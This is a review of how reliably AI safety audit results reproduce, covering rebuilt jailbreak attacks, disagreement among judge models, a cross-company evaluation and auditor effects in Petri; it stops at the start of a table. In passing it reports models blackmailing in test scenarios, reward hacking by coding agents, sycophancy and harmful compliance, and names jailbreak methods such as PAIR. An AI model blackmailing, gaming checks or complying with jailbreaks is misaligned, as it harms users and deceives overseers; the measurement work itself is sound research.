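A second team can check an audit's finding, for instance that a particular attack makes a particular model misbehave, or its rate, such as success on 88% of harmful requests. Published checks have confirmed findings more reliably than rates. Most of these checks were not independent replications, because the second team either rebuilt the original test or ran a different test on the same system. Two teams rarely seem to test the same claim separately on the same version of a model and then compare results.

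### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

The most extensive check covers jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025 and compared the new success rates with the published ones.

AI models rebuilt the attacks. One model read the paper and wrote a detailed plan, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent it back if anything was missing. For 22 of the attacks, the models could also consult the original code. The team then chose one published result for each attack, usually against GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and ran the rebuilt attack with the same set of requests on the same target. It kept the original judge where it could and otherwise used GPT-4o, which also replaced human judges on three attacks. Because the targets are old, the results are more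 informative about repeating a measurement than about the safety of current models.

All 30 attacks worked again. The lowest reproduced rate was 42%, for an attack that its developers had reported at 41.6%.

The rates themselves matched less well. On average they were only 0.26 points above the published ones, but that figure is close to zero because excesses and shortfalls cancel out. The new rate was within 5 points of the published one for 18 attacks, between 5 and 10 points away for six, and more than 10 points away for the remaining six. The extremes were 16 points too low and 20 points too high. Ignoring direction, the average gap was about 6 points. (The paper gives 5.7, but three of its listed gaps don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating from the rates gives 5.9.)

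Sorting the attacks by their published rates reveals a pattern:

| Published rate | Attacks | Came back lower | Came back higher | Average change | Average gap in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 15 | 10 | 3 | −3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Below 90% | 15 | 4 | 11 | +3.7 points | 7.5 points |

A published rate near 100% has little room to rise, and it is more likely to include some good luck, which won't carry over to a repeat. The highest published rates are therefore likely to fall a little when someone repeats the test. The closer agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because two strong attacks on a vulnerable model will both score close to 100% even if they differ in other ways.

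Chance could explain a good part of the gaps. Most of the reproduced rates on AdvBench, the set of requests used for 23 of the attacks, are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the team typically ran 50 requests. If two teams each tested 50 independent requests and the true rate was 80%, their results would differ by about 6 points on average. The actual difference due to chance is probably smaller, because the same requests tend to succeed or fail each time. Working out how much of a given gap is due to chance would take several runs of each attack.

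### Why the rates differed

When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, a different AI agent looked for errors and repaired the code. Fang and colleagues report that this cut the average shortfall on the six attacks with the largest shortfalls from 16.2 points to 7.6, with five of the six improving. The final rates in their results table imply a smaller remaining shortfall, about 5.7 points, for the six attacks marked as repaired. Mistakes in the rebuild probably caused much of the original shortfall, but some of the improvement may be luck, because the team kept a repaired version only if it scored at least as high as the first.

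The team made no such repairs to attacks whose rates came out too high, although a rate 20 points too high is as far from the published result as one 20 points too low. Without the repairs, the average across all 30 attacks would have been roughly 2 points below the published rates instead of slightly above them. The team attributes the 20-point excess to more dependable retries, which left fewer invalid or refused responses and in effect made its version a stronger attack than the original.

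Missing details in the papers were another cause. For five attacks, the team compared a version rebuilt from the paper alone with one that also used the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, against a published average of 77%. One complicated attack, with a published success rate of 100%, reached only about 51% without the code.

The 20-point benefit of having the code may not be typical, because the five attacks included those with the largest excesses. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code. Their reproduced success rates averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, and none differed by more than 12 points. A written description is often enough to get near the published rate, but for a complicated attack it can omit details that half the successes depend on.

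The result also depended on which AI model wrote the plan for rebuilding the attack. For the same complicated attack, with the original code available, replacing that model cut the reproduced rate from 100% to 46%. With no plan at all, the rate was 94%. A second team that got 46% might well conclude that the published figure was wrong, when the problem was its own plan. On a simpler attack, the same replacement made almost no difference.

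Even a faithful rebuild can give a different rate. Fang and colleagues manually compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code, using eight criteria such as the order of steps, the search budget and the settings. All four passed, but one had produced a rate 13.5 points above the published one. For the attack with the largest remaining shortfall, 16 points, the team found that the core logic already matched the original and suspected smaller differences, such as message formatting, the default limit on response length and the provider's behaviour. All the targets were hosted models, so their developers may also have changed them since the original tests.

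The project confirms that published jailbreaks usually perform as their developers reported, at least on the same models. But because it reused the original requests and, for most attacks, the same kind of judge, it would have repeated any flaws in them.

### The same responses under three judges

When Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge but kept the attacks the same, the rates changed much more than they had between the original and rebuilt jailbreaks. The team tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests per model, or 150 cases per attack. They judged the responses with the refusal-phrase check and the rubric-following AI model described earlier, and with a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses.

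The largest discrepancy was for attacks in languages for which models have little training data. The phrase check counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the rubric judge 4 (2.7%). These attacks ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The team read the 50 responses that represented these attacks on Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response gives the attacker nothing useful, but the phrase check counts it as a success because it contains no refusal.

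Some of that difference comes from how each procedure chose among several responses, rather than from the judges' verdicts. The phrase check counted a success if any response passed. The classifier evaluated only one response, which a separate scoring model picked. The rubric judge scored every response and kept the highest score.

The DeepInception attack avoids this complication because it produced only one response per request. Of 150 cases, the phrase check counted 99 as successes, the rubric judge 56 and the classifier none. The classifier was stricter than the rubric judge here but far more lenient on the low-resource languages, so no single correction for strictness would make their counts agree.

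Averaging over all eight attacks gives a success rate for each model under each judge:

| Target | Phrase check | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Vicuna was the most vulnerable model in this small sample whichever judge did the scoring, but the rates changed with the judge. Llama 2's rate was more than four times as high under one judge as under another.

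These results show how rates change with a different judge, but not how they change when a team repeats the whole test. Nguyen and colleagues never repeated a complete run, and they don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. The SimpleAudit experiments described earlier are a better guide to variation between runs.

The team also adapted the attacks to its own models and computing budget, and didn't try to match published scores. PAIR, an attack used in both studies, shows how much a success rate can vary when conditions aren't matched. Its developers reported 62% against GPT-4, and Fang and colleagues obtained 64% in matched settings. Nguyen and colleagues limited PAIR to nine responses per request and ran it against their three smaller models, obtaining 8% to 34% under the rubric judge and 88% to 96% under the phrase check. These figures don't contradict each other,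 because the targets, budgets and judges all differ. But a report that gave only "the success rate of PAIR" could truthfully use almost any of them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the best-known case of two teams auditing the same systems, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other could complete its tests. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

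Each company used its own scenarios, auditors and judges, so the exercise wasn't a replication, and both warned against exact comparisons. But both reports cover the same six models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4), so the companies separately answered a few of the same questions.

| Question | Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic) | OpenAI |
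|---|---|---|
| Are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker than o3? | Yes, they help more readily with misuse | Yes, they are easier to jailbreak |
| Is o4-mini as robust as o3? | No, it does worse on misuse | Broadly yes, on a set of standard jailbreaks |
| Is o3 more robust than the Claude models? | Similar or better with one auditor, no better with another | Slightly, but mostly because of judge errors on one test |
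| Which models deceive or scheme least? | No scores reported | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, and they agreed most clearly that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the weaker models. In Anthropic's simulations, both models gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, often when the simulated user simply asked. OpenAI found them more susceptible to jailbreaks than the models that reason before answering, and said that Anthropic's results on the strength of OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own internal findings.

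Some of the results are also more credible because they went against the interests of the company reporting them. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was at least as well behaved as its own. OpenAI attributed most of its models' apparent lead on one jailbreak test to errors that counted against Claude.

Anthropic and OpenAI got different results on o4-mini, perhaps because they ran different tests. Anthropic's auditor held long conversations and often gave the target a system prompt that encouraged cooperation. OpenAI applied about 20 variations to each of 60 prohibited questions. A model could resist standard tricks like these and still go along with a permissive system prompt, so both results could be correct. Anthropic's summary is also more favorable to o4-mini than its detailed findings are, describing both o3 and o4-mini as aligned as well as the Claude models or better overall.

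The size of o3's lead over Claude varied even within each company's own results. Anthropic's main auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4, worked through 250 prepared scenarios. The company then ran a different auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which devised its own tests and made 50 attempts at each model. In those tests, o3 was no longer ahead of the Claude 4 models. At OpenAI, a manual review found that the automated judge had often marked a response as a failure when the model had declined by steering the user elsewhere. Claude models declined this way more often, so the errors lowered their scores more. OpenAI concluded that most of the measured gap between the Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini didn't reflect a real difference.

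There is only one set of results on deception. Bowman and colleagues tried to test for it, but their auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios as intended, and their judge had trouble following the consequences of the targets' actions. They saw little in the transcripts that worried them and withheld the scores.

Outside testers can also introduce errors because they know the target model less well. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and o3 with a text-only tool-use format it had built for Claude. The two models made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, typically by writing that they would use a tool and then not using it. Bowman and colleagues think these errors complicate the results on deception but not those on misuse or flattery.

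Another of Anthropic's tests put models in invented situations where they could blackmail someone. The researchers had to modify the scenarios to run the test on o3 and o4-mini. They observed blackmail in 9% of samples for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, but say these figures aren't comparable with those for other models. They recommend treating the results as "existence proofs" that the models will do such things for certain prompts, not as measurements of how misaligned each model is. On that reading, another team could confirm the finding by reproducing a single case, even if it got a quite different percentage.

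### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Government institutes have tested models together, but a joint test gives only one result. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The report deals mainly with what the model can do in cyberattacks. Its one finding about safeguards is that they did not prevent Kimi K3 from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations in the tests.

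One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed every step in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The single success shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack but is weak evidence of how often it does, so a second team could see no completions in ten attempts without contradicting the first result.

A separate audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), followed in August. It covers misalignment, honesty, refusals, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and knowledge that could be misused. It has little in common with the government test except that both examined the same model, so it can add to what is known about Kimi K3 but can't replicate the institutes' main results.

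Any second team would face the problem that "Kimi K3" can mean several different systems, and Agarwal's design does address this. He tested the model on the developer's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and tested the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no upstream filter. A result that holds in both settings is more likely to come from the model itself, but one that appears in a single setting is harder to explain because the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all differed. He also ran three other models over the same period as controls, which helps show whether an odd result comes from the target or from the test.

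The two institutes and the nonprofit SaferAI have also tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. In the institutes' simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Both results put GLM-5.2 behind the leading US models, but the sizes of the gaps can't be compared because one is measured in months and the other in steps, and the two tests used different models for comparison.

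SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it received. The institutes found permissive safeguards in a different open-weight model, Kimi K3, so their finding points to the same weakness but doesn't confirm SaferAI's result.

A true replication of part of the Kimi K3 assessment should be possible, because one of its benchmarks is public and others can run the same model from its official weights. The institutes scored the model at 32% on that benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks and comes from Carnegie Mellon University. A second team using the same settings could check both that score and the finding that Kimi K3 failed to reach the most serious type of exploit on any task.

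## Whether another judge gives the same score

When Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge, one attack's success rate fell from 96% to 3%. A harsh judge can still compare two systems fairly if it is equally harsh on both, but the comparison can be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes, or different ones, on one of them.

### How a judge's errors change a score

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Let α be the target's true failure rate. A share α of the responses are then real failures, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are acceptable, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the failure rate that an audit should expect to report:

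expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, yet one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. These error rates would produce that result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
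| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

The judge catches more of system A's failures but also raises more false alarms about it. An audit report that gave only the judge's accuracy would not show this difference.

A judge's error rate can differ between target models. Chouldechova's team cites researchers whose judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The error rate can also differ between attacks. Some attacks work by confusing the target, and a judge may mistake the garbled response for compliance.

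*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, the judges did little better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the target, the attack and the type of harm. When the attack was a plain request, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. But people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals that are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy over a whole audit would probably be much higher.

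### Recovering the true rate

If the auditors know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

α = (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%, and for system B (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%. Statisticians published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

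The correction requires people to label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. The sample must include real failures, to estimate the TPR, and acceptable responses, to estimate the FPR. Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged shows how many of its flags are correct, but not how many failures it missed. FAR.AI's leaderboard lacked the labels for a correction because its human-labelled sample contained no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models.

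The labels also add uncertainty. If the judge scores *n* responses and people label *m*₁ real failures and *m*₀ acceptable responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[rate(1 − rate)/*n* + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 100 labels of each kind for system A, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, no matter how many responses the judge scores. If system B has its own 200 labels, the margin of error on the difference between the two systems is about 13 points. The correction would remove the false gap of 14 points, but 400 labels would still be too few to detect a real gap of 10 points.

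False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If a target fails 2% of the time and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the judge should flag 6.7% of responses on average, and nearly three-quarters of those will be acceptable.

A score of zero can mislead for the opposite reason. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, warns that when a judge misses most failures, a reported rate of 0% can't put a limit on the true rate without human data. A judge that catches one failure in five has an 11% chance of missing ten failures in a row, if its errors are independent.

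### Twelve versions of a judge prompt

The wording of a judge's instructions can change a score considerably, even if the judge model stays the same. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six had the judge assess each response claim by claim, and six had it give one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four combinations had three wordings.

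Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under every judging prompt, so any change in a model's failure rate came from the judging.

| Target | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing in points | Largest swing from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
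| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

(Some swings differ from the rates beside them by a tenth of a point because of rounding.)

Most of the variation came from the prompts' wording. DeepSeek's rate was 13.3% when a claim-by-claim prompt called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when a similar prompt called it "a seasoned content safety specialist". The prompts differed in other phrases too, so the job title may not be the cause.

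The order of the models changed much less. Zhang measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Between prompts, τ averaged 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed on slightly less than one pair on average.

Zhang also drew 1,000 random resamples of the 400 requests and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude, 67.9% for Kimi and Claude, and 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. A single dissenting prompt counts as a reversal, so these percentages can make the disagreement look larger than it is. On the original 400 requests, GLM-5 had a higher failure rate than Claude under nine prompts. Claude's was higher under two, by 1.8 and 0.2 points, and the two models tied under one. The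 evidence is too weak to rank GLM-5 and Claude, but it doesn't show that their order is random.

DeepSeek was the least safe model under every prompt. Zhang also describes MiniMax's rank as the safest model as stable, but MiniMax and GPT-4.1 swapped places in 51.5% of resamples, and both scored 4.2% under one prompt.

The swings also varied greatly between categories of harm:

| Category | Requests | Average rate | Swing in points |
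|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so its swing alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together can move it by less than 3. These figures are approximate, because the category averages imply an overall rate of about 9%, but the rates for the six models average about 12%. Zhang suggests that copyright is sensitive because people dispute whether, for example, paraphrasing protected text is harmful. The shared definition may also fit copyright poorly, since a song lyric isn't information that enables anything.

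No prompt flagged any response in the harassment category, so the zero for harassment doesn't show that the prompts would produce the same scores on harassing text. Each category also has sampling error, which is largest in small categories such as harassment.

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. The average τ fell to 0.74, and GLM-5 gave the highest failure rates. But GLM-5 had received the third wording of every prompt, and those wordings had usually produced the highest rates when Claude was the judge. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the wording.

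Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is right. DeepSeek's true failure rate could be close to 13%, close to 38% or outside that range.

### What researchers count as harm

Judges also disagree because researchers mean different things by a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, only five of which developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the judge model. Most of the papers therefore took their criterion from someone else's dataset, classifier or prompt.

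To see how much this matters, the team ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench, and gave the same responses to eight judges taken from common practice. For one attack, GCG, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses. The human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judges' rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

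| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to human labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| Flagged by the HarmBench classifier | 23 (4.4%), of which 17 correct | 10 (1.9%), all correct |
| Flagged by OpenAI Moderation | 18 (3.5%), of which 7 correct | 40 (7.7%), of which 6 correct |

The HarmBench classifier caught 77% of the successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 38% of those on Llama 3. Most of its misses on Llama 3 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Its input is the response without the request, and the mention of a bomb seems to trigger the flag. These are real cases of the unequal error rates in Chouldechova's example, although the numbers are small and the labels come from one person.

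Wan and colleagues distinguish mistakes like these from differences in how judges define success. Llama 3 responded to one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a parody that could mislead nobody. Some judges check whether the model did what was requested, and others check whether the response could cause harm. The human labels used both criteria. For weapons or hacking, giving the requested steps counted as a success even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be believable enough to do damage.

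The cutoff on a grading scale also affects the success rate. One judge graded responses from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Agreement figures can hide all this when failures are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 95% of the human labels. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

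κ is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Among the eight judges, it ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for a GPT-4o prompt with explicit criteria. Raw agreement can be much higher than κ on general tasks too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on comparisons of chatbot answers and found that raw agreement with people exceeded κ by 33 to 41 points. Two of the models gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time when asked again, yet clearly favoured answers in a particular position.

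### Levels and order

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that judges disagree mostly about levels, and that a buyer choosing between systems needs only the order. The error formula shows when this is right. If the TPR and FPR are the same for systems A and B, the expected gap between their scores is

rate of A − rate of B = (TPR − FPR) × (α of A − α of B)

If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on both systems, it will rank them correctly on average but understate the gap between them. If its error rates differ between the systems, the ranking is reliable only when the true gap is large enough. With the error rates in Chouldechova's example, system B would have to fail 23 percentage points more often than system A before its expected score looked worse.

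Several studies support the reply. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which tests models in Bengali, had two judges score 15,822 responses. They gave overall success rates of 53.6% and 50.0%, and their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.98. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark, also used two judges. On one part of the benchmark, the success rate was 13.8% if both judges had to flag a response and 30.9% if one was enough, but the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same. In *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms, agreement between judges varied with the type of harm, but the ranking of 11 models held when the team left out any one judge.

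These rankings cover models that may differ widely. Even if the rankings correlate highly across a dozen models, they can reverse the order of the two a buyer is considering. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a panel of five judges. Claude Fable 5 was the most robust of three models no matter how many votes were needed to count a failure. Fable 5.1 looked weaker than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but stronger when one or two votes were enough.

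How much stricter one judge is than another can also depend heavily on the target model. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two judges score the same responses to medical questions. The stricter judge's unsafe rate was 54 points above the other's for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 5 points above it for Grok 4.3, so changing the judge would shift the difference between the two models' unsafe rates by 49 points. An added safety prompt improved safety under both judges, by 24.7 points with one and 13.1 with the other.

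Ranking targets in the right order is also not enough for an organisation that sets a maximum failure rate. Gautam and colleagues found that a judge can rank targets correctly while giving severe failures a mild grade or a pass. Their smallest judge gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the responses that their largest judge had rated as high or critical. The figure was about 10% for two mid-sized judges and 4% for the largest judge when it scored the responses again. The comparison treats the largest judge's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal failures that all the judges missed.

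### Panels, human labels and ranges

Judge panels take a vote among several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out, but this works poorly when the judges make the same errors. The adjustment for prompts written from the same template also applies to judges. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to roughly *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)φ] independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With φ at 0.39, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel.

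*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in safety judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safer of two responses in 300 pairs. The three judges come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge alone. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models provided as much evidence as about 3.1 independent judges and was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for its average member. With only 300 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

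Panels can also make a result look more certain than it is, because they add votes without adding responses. In one of Hossain's experiments, an analysis that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while an analysis that counted each item once found one in 52%.

Human labels can reveal errors that all the judges share, which a panel can't. Schwinn and colleagues found some harmful requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. But auditors need enough labels for each target. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one system's labels for another can make the error worse. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models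 with a shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

Separate labels for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. A different method starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. This gave the correct direction but overstated the gap at 15 points. Fiedler advises auditors to check TPR − FPR for each system first and to weaken their claims if it is low or differs between systems.

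Reporting a range takes much less work. Zhang suggests giving the lowest and highest rates across several judge prompts, and Wan and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds under more than one judge. The range depends on which judges the team happened to choose, and the true rate can lie outside it if the judges share an error, so it isn't a confidence interval.

For comparing two systems, the range of the difference between them is more useful than a separate range for each. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek's rate was 5 to 15 points higher than GLM-5's under each of the 12 prompts. The separate ranges overlap (13% to 38% for DeepSeek and 8% to 27% for GLM-5), so on their own they would suggest that the two systems can't be ranked.

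Running several judges also shows where human labels would help most. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes the human labeller found. If people read every disputed response but only a sample of the rest, the corrected rate must account for the different sampling rates.

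## Whether the score depends on the auditor and the test setting

The auditor invents the situation, plays the user and decides whether to push harder or give up, so changing the auditor can change what the target does. Even with identical instructions, two auditors may put a target through quite different tests. Changing the judge can affect only the score, because the judge scores a conversation that already exists.

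Gautam and colleagues call the auditor the crucial design choice in an instrument like theirs, partly because an auditor that is too strong can hide the differences between targets. When they added GPT-5 to their pool of auditors and judges, partial η², their measure of each factor's effect on the score, was about 0.46 for the target and 0.39 for the auditor. The auditor's effect matters outside research too, because Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

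### Giving the auditor something to read

In October 2026, Slater and colleagues reported how much a Petri score changes when the auditor gets extra background material. The targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, acted as coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited both targets, so in one of the four pairs Grok audited itself. Three other models scored every conversation on Petri's 1-to-10 scale.

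The team studied three behaviours. Reward hacking here means making a project's checks pass without doing the work they check. Harmful compliance means building something harmful because the request looks like part of an ordinary task. Sycophancy means endorsing a defective code change when the user insists on it.

In the standard condition, the auditor had only its instructions. In the codebase condition, it could also draw on a real open-source project. In the transcript condition, it could read how the same target had behaved on a benchmark for a similar behaviour. Each combination had 20 runs, apart from one that lost two runs because the transcripts were too long for one of the judges. The average reward-hacking scores were:

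| Auditor and target | Standard | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

In the standard condition, the score for this behaviour depended more on the auditor than on the target. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Grok as the auditor raised one target's score by 3.1 points and the other's by 2.2. Replacing the target changed the score by less than a point.

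The codebase lowered the score in both pairs with Grok as auditor. The other two pairs already scored near the bottom of the scale, so their scores could not fall much. The transcripts raised the score in all four pairs.

Slater and colleagues summarise these effects as odds ratios. The odds of scoring above a given level are the share of runs above it divided by the share at or below it, and the odds ratio is the odds with the extra material divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio was 0.28 for the codebase (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52) and 24.7 for the transcripts (12 to 49). If half of the standard runs scored above a given level, about 22% of the codebase runs and 96% of the transcript runs would score above it, assuming the ratio is the same at every level of the scale.

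Along with the transcripts, the auditor had received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, which describes how coding agents cheat. The team ran 20 more audits for each pair with the abstract but no transcripts, and the abstract alone produced most of the rise. The transcripts added a little, mainly when Grok was the target. So a score could move by several points depending on whether a team happens to include a paragraph of background.

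The effect of the transcripts also disappeared when the team used five reward-hacking scenarios that other researchers had written in different words. Access to a library of codebases and other real materials had a more robust effect, lowering the scores in three of the four pairs.

That drop has at least two possible explanations. A target may behave better when the situation looks real, or the codebase may limit the auditor to a scenario that offers less temptation. In the main experiment, the judges' realism ratings rose noticeably in only two pairs, the same two in which reward hacking fell. That fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

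The five scenarios came from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), whose results differed from those of Slater's team. Kissane's team gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tests. The two studies used different targets and auditors, but the scoring scale may also partly explain the difference. Kissane's team asked its judge a yes-or-no question. When Slater's team scored its new audits with that question instead of the 10-point scale, its codebase effect wasn't significant either.

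### Whether the order of the targets changes

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either kind of material on harmful compliance or sycophancy scores. But opposite effects can cancel in an average and still matter to someone comparing two models. For example, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from about 3.4 to 5.0.

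Subtracting Grok's average from DeepSeek's shows what a buyer would have concluded from each version of the audit. A positive number means that DeepSeek looked worse:

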